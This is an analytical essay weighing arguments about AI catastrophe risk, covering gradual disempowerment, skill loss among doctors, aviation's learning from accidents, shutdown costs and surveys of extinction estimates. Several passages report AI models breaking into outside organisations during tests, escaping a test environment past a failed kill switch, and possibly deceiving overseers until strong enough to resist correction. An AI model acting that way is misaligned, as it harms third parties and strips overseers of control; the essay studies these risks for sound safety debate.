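The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen in a thriving economy, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is concerned with societal collapse. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very advanced AI does overwhelming damage at once, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, many lesser harms weaken a society over a long period until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. People usually discuss these harms, such as misinformation, surveillance and unfair automated decisions, as questions of ethics.

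Suppose a society starts with 100 units of reserves, meaning money, trust and spare staff, and AI-related harms use up five units each year. If it rebuilds five a year, its reserves stay at 100. If it rebuilds only three, it will have 50 left after 25 years, and a 60-unit shock that it could have absorbed at the start will overwhelm it. The hypothesis depends on the rate of repair as much as on the number of harms, so a long list of harms does not establish it.

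Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains why repair might fall behind. He makes three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- These will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately.
- The total could amount to an existential catastrophe.

These harms interact mostly by weakening a society's ability to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes governments less effective. Dealing with one emergency uses up staff and money needed for the next, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many of the effects, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is going wrong.

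Bales assumes a fairly ordinary future in which no single actor dominates the world at first, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. Even so, he describes three routes to catastrophe: a few people could gain extreme power, competing groups could hand most decisions to AI, or an AI takeover could succeed against a society too weak to resist it. The second route closely resembles the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bales claims only that these routes are plausible enough to investigate, and he mostly sets aside ways that AI might help, such as by strengthening cyber defences or making governments more capable. His model is useful for finding weak points, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

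Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies have movements, strikes and elections that can reverse a trend. This is a strong objection to treating the slide as the default, although Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and argue that economic pressure would weaken it. In his own alternative, Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

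### A story that ends in starvation

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate the unintentional category of their taxonomy with a story in which humanity gradually goes extinct. By 2026 language models handle much of the world's business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and people grow fond of them. Over the next two years, more and more jurisdictions give certain robots the same legal rights as humans. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon make up most of the world's producers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they are poor and outnumbered, and within a few years most of those who remain starve.

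The story's speed is more plausible than it seems. Soon after 2027, robots make up about 2% of the humanoid figures in its big cities. If their number doubled every year, they would grow about fifty-fold and outnumber the people there in less than six years.

The legal step is much weaker. Voters would have to let robots own their earnings and vote, even though a manufacturer could build a million new voters in a year. Even people who believed that robots could suffer would have a strong reason to protect them another way. Most of the world would also have to do the same, because a few large countries that refused could keep farming.

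In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the end of farming depends on the legal step more than on profit. In Britain, a hectare of wheat sells for roughly £1,500 a year, while a hectare of solar panels can produce electricity worth more than £20,000. Farms survive because people have to eat. If too many fields became solar farms, food prices would rise until growing wheat was profitable again, as long as hungry people had money. During the famine of the 1840s, Ireland exported food while its poor starved because they couldn't pay for it. The scenario requires almost everyone to be unable to buy food, which is hard to explain if people still own the robots or can tax them.

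The story also does not fit neatly under accidental collapse. When some people turn to violence, machines kill them "as pests", which is a deliberate act even if nobody set out to exterminate humanity.

### What happens to skills when AI does the work

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for bowel growths that might become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review of the resulting study, reports how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, when working without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

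That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study was not randomised. The patients differed before and after, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference alone should have raised detection slightly. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI and then showed no significant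 gain or loss without it.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Its margin of error includes a fall among the experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%. The studies also used different AI products and counted different growths. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

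Even if the Polish loss is real, adopting the AI could be a sensible choice. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Very roughly, combining the two results, a clinic's detection rate rises eight percentage points when the AI is working and falls six when it is not. The clinic therefore detects more overall unless the AI is unavailable more than 57% of the time. A clinic could become dependent on AI through a decision that was good for its patients, which is the pattern Kulveit and colleagues fear on a larger scale. However, neither the experienced Norwegian doctors nor those at Zhou's own hospital found significantly more with AI.

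Experiments outside medicine can isolate the cause better, but they cover minutes rather than careers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. This group solved 57% of the last three problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74%. Part of the gap arose because the researchers excluded people who got fewer than three of the first 12 right, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 667 people and tested everyone's ability first, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%.

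How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems by themselves, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. People chose how to use it, so existing differences between them may partly explain the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was removed.

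For society as a whole, the evidence of dependence on AI is much weaker than the evidence of adoption. None of these studies measures society-wide dependence, and national accounts don't report the share of GDP produced by AI. The spread of AI by 2026 doesn't show how much essential work people could no longer take back from it.

### Whether owners and voters could reverse it

The simplest objection to the idea that humans could gradually lose control is that each step is a choice people can later reverse, for example by cancelling a contract or repealing a law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses letting AI agents operate through companies with human owners, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

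Competition makes it harder to keep people in control because control can shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose companies that keep people in charge hold 90% of an industry's capital and grow by 5% a year, while fully automated companies hold the rest and grow by 10%. The automated companies will hold more than half of the capital after about 47 years. If they grow by 30% a year instead, it will take about ten years.

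A law that binds every company would remove this advantage, just as child labour laws removed the advantage of employing children, so competition between companies does not defeat the objection. Competition between countries is harder to deal with. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries limit AI and others don't, the strongest economies will be those whose people have the least influence. Governments have sometimes solved such problems together, as they did with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and has been ratified by every member of the United Nations. But industry found affordable substitutes for those chemicals, whereas a country that gave up automated decision-making might have to accept slower growth for as long as its rivals kept using it.

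People could also lose the ability to take a task back from AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. Each time they bypass it, they become less able to exercise it, until people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions.

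An office can lose a skill completely without any dramatic decision, even if none of its staff ever gets worse at it. Imagine a tax office with 1,000 inspectors whose ages are evenly spread over 40-year careers. AI takes over the routine work, the office stops hiring, and 25 inspectors retire each year. If the office would need 300 inspectors to work without AI, it falls below that number in the 29th year, although no more people retire that year than in any other. Training replacements would then take years, and there would be few experienced inspectors left to teach them. The colonoscopy and fraction studies provide little evidence about this kind of loss, because they tested people who still had the job or had just learned the task.

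### Machines that serve their owners

Another objection is that humans would keep control even if AI did nearly all the work. If the machines obey their owners, the profits go to people, many of whom hold shares through their pensions, and governments can tax the rest. An obedient AI could even warn its owner that he would lose control under a proposed arrangement.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership does not guarantee lasting power. They cite England's landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Since the entrepreneurs were also people, the example is good evidence that power can move between human groups, but not that humanity as a whole could lose it. If AI remains obedient, rule by a small group of owners seems more likely than rule by nobody. That would still be bad for everyone else, and Bales counts extreme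 concentration of power as a possible existential catastrophe in its own right.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. The argument has some merit. A patient who chooses a better surgeon keeps control of her health, even though she can't perform the operation herself, because she can refuse it or go to another hospital. Delegation to AI is safe in the same way only if people keep the power to dismiss it and can tell when they should.

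If AI systems pursue resources for themselves, ownership protects people less. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions would still protect people only if the share of resources people need is smaller than what AI would lose without human help plus what it would lose by fighting them. Suppose people need 10% of everything produced. If AI would lose 25% of output without human workers and another 5% in a conflict, it does better by leaving people their share. If automation cuts the first loss to 2%, AI would lose only 7% by taking the 10%. Laws could still protect people after that point, but someone would have to enforce them. If AI systems did, people's safety would depend on whether those systems were aligned.

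### Why earlier machines raised wages

Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries, and living standards have risen enormously. This is the best historical evidence against the argument, and anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

Kulveit and colleagues say that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all mental work. A translator who can translate ten pages a day might finish 50 if software produces the first draft and she only corrects it, and her pay can rise because each hour of her work produces more. But once software can do the corrections just as well for £5 a day, clients have no reason to pay her more than that. In a simplified projection in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages across the economy likewise rise for a time, then collapse before automation is complete.

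Horses went through something similar. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, after decades in which railways had increased the need for animals to carry goods to and from stations. By 1960, after lorries and tractors had taken over that work too, it had about three million. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote. Whether the comparison applies to them depends on whether property and votes still give people power once their labour has lost its value. No earlier period of automation has tested this.

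### What would tell the two sides apart

Many of the indicators people watch will not settle the dispute, because both sides can expect AI use to spread, output to grow and elections to continue. Both can also accept that wages might rise for some years.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and the complexity of new laws. These would show how much people had delegated, but a high figure alone would not show that they had lost control because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change them.

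Attempts to take back control would be much more informative. A hospital could switch off its AI for one week every year and record errors, delays and costs during that week. A steady rise over the years would support the argument that people lose the ability to work without AI, while level results would count against it. When voters or shareholders decide to withdraw an AI system, researchers could record whether it was withdrawn, how long that took and what it cost.

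The claim about states needs a different test, because it predicts that governments will treat people differently when they no longer need their work. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30% in several democracies and their laws and public services still followed what voters wanted, Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong about how much governments' good behaviour depends on needing workers. If elections remained fair but policy drifted furthest from what voters wanted in the countries where labour's share fell most, that would be strong evidence for their claim.

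## Whether errors would be noticed and corrected in time

Dangerous technologies have usually become safe after people learned from accidents, and rarely because somebody foresaw everything that could go wrong. After enough boilers burst, bridges fell and trains collided, engineers and governments changed what they did. This history is the best argument against premise 3. If people learn from AI's small failures in the same way, they will correct the most dangerous errors before any of them can bring down a civilisation.

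### AI as a normal technology

The fullest version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they call it "normal" because they think its effects will take decades and people can keep control of it with methods they already have, such as regulation and good engineering.

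A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. One reason for this caution is that complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds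 of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safety depends mostly on safeguards where AI is used, rather than on the model itself. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but a spam filter or a browser warning can still stop the fraud. They expect similar safeguards to catch misaligned systems, because organisations try a system on small jobs before they trust it with large ones. If a robot sent to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would withdraw it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

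They therefore prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, to restrictions on the models that companies may release. They argued in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that restrictions gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Repairing a power grid's software, by contrast, helps protect it no matter who attacks. When worms first spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed repairs more efficiently, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

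The same essay concedes that schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, that governments have invested too little in resilience, and that the transition to AI will not be smooth "by default". This is gloomier than Narayanan's assessment the year before, in his World Bank conference slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, where he judged preparation for catastrophic risks to be "on track".

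His most recent account, the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), reports that over about two years the accuracy of agents from three leading companies rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving consistent results and failing in ways that people can undo. Poor reliability gives cautious buyers a reason to wait, which supports his view that adoption will be slow. It also makes accidents more likely for buyers who don't wait. He mentions agents that deleted live data at companies that had automated too hastily.

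In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests. This fits badly with the claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Slow adoption could not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's model could break into the company whether or not it had adopted the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what they say about jobs but questions their framework in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). According to them, he objects that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, so older technologies are a poor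 guide to its risks.

### What aviation learned from its accidents

Commercial aviation shows how well people can learn from failure. The statistician Arnold Barnett and his co-author Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying was about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell almost fortyfold while airlines carried far more people in far more automated aircraft.

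In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. British investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until it split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal. Manufacturers in other countries used the findings too. Twenty years later, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the US government set up a system that lets pilots report mistakes in confidence, so that airlines can learn from near misses.

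Aviation companies and regulators have also failed to correct an error in time. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

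These cases suggest four conditions under which early failures protect people from later ones:

- They are visible, so people find out what happened and why.
- They are survivable, so enough remains to put things right.
- They are similar to later failures, so the remedy still works.
- Someone acts on them before the next one.

A calculation shows how much depends on meeting all four. Suppose a technology has 100 small, survivable failures for every catastrophic one. A small failure leads to a complete remedy only if people notice it, it resembles the catastrophe, and they act in time. If each of these independently has probability q, then for every catastrophe, 100q³ small failures would lead to a remedy. The chance that the catastrophe comes before any remedy is therefore 1/(1 + 100q³).

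| Probability of each condition (q) | Chance that the catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 56% |

The number of small failures depends on survivability. If there were only five small failures for every catastrophe, the figure in the middle row would rise from 7.4% to about 62%.

### How AI's failures compare

Organisations can miss an AI failure even when they are its victims, whereas an air crash is hard to overlook. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that two companies affected by Anthropic's tests did not notice until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face did notice that an AI agent had attacked it and announced this on 16 July, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it learned only the following week that the agent was OpenAI's. By then, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026),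 neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report and an assessment by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, found no published results by 16 August. Air crash investigations also take months, but the investigators do not work for the airline. Laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents are new.

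Developers can sometimes detect trouble quickly. When another OpenAI model got out of its test environment on 20 September, a monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers within another three, according to 北京商报. But in December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

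Slow harm is even harder to notice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that people will lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly", without obvious alarms at the start. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect some uses of AI to be like transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, and others to be like social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act.

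Every AI failure so far has been survivable, which supports the view that people have time to learn. But a flaw in a widely shared AI model could affect all its users at once, whereas a plane crash kills a few hundred people at most, and regulators can then ground every aircraft of that type.

The third condition, similarity, is the most doubtful. Metal weakens under repeated stress today just as it did in 1954, so the lesson of the Comet still applies. Some lessons about AI carry over to the next model, such as checking that a test has no open internet connection, but others carry over less well. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's training already penalised this kind of escape when the September incident happened.

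In the worst case, a system would behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, and people would come to trust it because of its good record. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to detect it. It is reasonable to hope that these methods will catch crude deception, but they are harder to rely on as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

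### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's response to its failures is the best evidence that AI companies act on warnings. On 18 August, after the July attack, it paused some training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. After the September incident, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided not to restart the training run where the escape happened, although it considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones.

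During the second pause, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

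The company also changed its rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

This response was much faster than Boeing's in 2018, and it followed incidents in which nobody died. But the measures OpenAI took after July did not prevent the escape in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed during that escape. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. It had promised in its written policy to halt development of any model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the July attack,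 Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* asked whether the model involved had reached that level, and the company did not answer.

A company that pauses alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with other developers. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies may find it difficult to agree.

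### Whether preventing accidents removes the warnings

If companies and governments act mainly after accidents, preventing small accidents might make a catastrophe more likely. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne made this argument in 2025. According to *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025), the three think that humanity's survival may require a permanent ban on advanced AI research, and that the public will not support one until it has seen AI do serious harm. Safety work that makes accidents rarer and milder would remove these "warning shots", so they suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

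Another paper, *AI Safety* by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on public opinion. It compares AI safety measures to chalk for a rock climber who is four feet up and certain to fall. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because it would help her climb higher and so fall further. The paper argues that safety measures likewise make a serious failure worse if the failure is certain and they only delay it until AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues define a serious failure as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

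The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose that without safety measures AI will certainly have a failure that kills 10,000 people, and that with them the first failure would kill a million. If failure is still certain, the measures multiply the deaths by 100. But if they also create a 99.5% chance that no such failure ever happens, the expected number of deaths falls to 5,000, half the number without them. The measures reduce expected deaths only if their chance of preventing failure altogether is above 99%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become good enough, because it depends on fallible people and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. They exempt aircraft maintenance checklists from the argument because these do not obviously make aircraft more dangerous, but they say it would have more force if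 transport were moving towards vehicles that carried millions of people.

In reply to the first argument, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone may let people come to serious harm for a ban that might never happen or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that the plan would work, since companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a huge one may come too late, and the most dangerous systems may give no warning. The July attack bears out their point about small accidents. Some experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology, and Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* found opinion split over whether OpenAI was confessing or advertising. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about rapid job losses to build support for a ban, but they admit that this is also ethically dubious because it means allowing harm.

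Aviation offers a way to learn without letting anyone get hurt, because airlines get warnings from pilots' confidential reports about flights that landed safely. OpenAI likewise paused after incidents it had been trying to prevent. However, reports of near misses would help engineers more than they would help a campaign for a ban, because a near miss frightens the public much less than a disaster.

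### The cost of switching a system off

Even people who notice and believe a warning may hesitate to act if they depend on the system. Sienicki and Sienicki say that switching off an AI system is a good safeguard when people can detect the danger in time, find the components responsible and stop them without creating a greater hazard. Growing dependence makes the last condition harder to meet.

A hypothetical water company uses AI to run its pumps and treatment works. The AI may be developing a fault that would do £100 million of damage, and a week's shutdown would prevent it. In the first year the staff can still run everything by hand, so a shutdown costs £1 million and is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1%. Ten years later most of those staff have left, a shutdown would cost £50 million, and managers who weigh the costs in the same way will wait until the chance is above 50%.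 If the evidence first suggests a 1% chance and the chance doubles every day, they will act between five and six days later than in the first year, even though they still have the legal right and the technical means to switch the system off.

OpenAI's September pause stopped only internal work, and 北京商报 reports that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers were unaffected. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a company would switch off a model that hospitals and banks relied on.

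Switching off one system may not stop the harm either, because other copies may still be running and people or programs may already have acted on its output. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallbacks, rehearsed procedures for changing over, and staff who keep their skills. If the water company kept enough trained staff to reduce the cost of a shutdown from £50 million to £5 million, its managers could justify a shutdown at a 5% chance of a fault instead of 50%. But it would have to pay those staff even in years when nothing went wrong, and a manager looking for savings would probably cut their jobs first.

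## How probable an AI catastrophe is and how far the estimates can be trusted

Premise 5 states that the chance of a permanent AI catastrophe is not negligible. Assessing that claim requires an estimate of the probability, just as the water company's managers needed some idea of how likely the fault was to decide when to switch off their AI. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash by counting crashes, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so every estimate is somebody's judgement. These estimates range from well under 1% to 99.99%.

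Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people discovered in September 2026 that leading AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. Researchers informally call such an estimate a p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Nobody can compare two people's figures without knowing which outcome each had in mind, and by what date.

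Those details easily get lost. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. These are different claims, since only the second specifies extinction and a time frame.

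### Who estimated what

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people whose short-range forecasts had a measured record of accuracy. Others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other large risks. They exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

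In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline specified. Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,321 answered this question. Their mean estimate was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, describes the results of a 2024 survey as coming soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey of researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could support this policy while putting the chance of catastrophe at either 1% or 50%.

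Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put more precise questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. It then asked for the same probability under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

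In September the Institute also began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, shows the median answer of four leading models. Two months later Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The remaining estimate in the table comes from one person, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

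| Who answered | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Another date or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | – | – | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | – | – | 0.38% | – |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | – | – | – | 5%, no date |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a global catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | – |
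| Expert panel, if progress is slow | AI causes a global catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | AI causes a global catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | – | 62% | – | – |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI causes a global catastrophe | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | – |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | – | – | – | 10%, no date |
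| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | – | – | – | Over 10% within ten years |

None of these figures covers accidents alone. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, the attack could count towards the rows on global catastrophe if it killed a billion people, and towards the rows on extinction too if it killed everyone. The seventh row also mixes accidents with deliberate attacks, because the forecasters most often expected its smaller event to come from AI errors in infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which are usually deliberate.

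The panel's figures don't measure permanence either, and premise 5 is about permanent catastrophe. If someone accepts the 5% figure for 2100, thinks half of such catastrophes would be accidents, and expects one in ten of those accidents to be permanent, they should put the chance of a permanent accidental catastrophe of this kind at 0.25%. They would still have to add the chance of losing control gradually, without mass death.

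Hubinger and the median expert expect different things to happen, so different definitions don't explain all the disagreement. The death of all humans can't be more likely than the death of more than a tenth of them over the same period. Yet Hubinger gives the death of all humans within ten years at least twice the probability that the median expert gives, even in the rapid world, to more than a tenth dying by 2050.

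The panel's estimates vary a good deal with the speed of AI progress. The experts' median is about 12 times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one for 2030, and five times higher for the later dates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier warning events to force protective rules first. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, puts the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030 at 23%, although a commenter there argued that the question did not support this reading. The rapid row deserves more weight if progress since then has been faster than the experts expected.

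### What wording and recruitment do to the answer

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a side experiment to the tournament, the Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower, among those who answered in the form "1 in X". People seem to have picked a number that felt ordinary for the format, since in everyday life percentages mostly describe things like elections, and odds of one in millions describe lotteries. The examples shown with each version may also have contributed.

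An employee of the Institute, commenting on the announcement, thought that experts and superforecasters were less susceptible to this effect because they had firmer views or more practice with probability. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still shift an estimate 750-fold, and the main tournament did not test for the effect.

AI Impacts defends its survey by pointing out that it used four different wordings, three of which produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. This is good evidence that small changes in wording don't matter much, but AI Impacts asked for the probability of something like extinction each time. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics object that asking such a question promotes the idea. A team at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worries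 them most about AI. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggested that most are not preoccupied with existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about a harm that is far more likely.

Who is surveyed matters at least as much. Organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend.

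The 2022 tournament had a milder form of the same problem. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Half the experts also dropped out, so those who remained may have been unusually committed to the subject. The 2026 panel's median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10%, lower than the 20% given by the tournament's experts. But the panel was a different group, so the lower figure does not show that experts became less worried over those four years.

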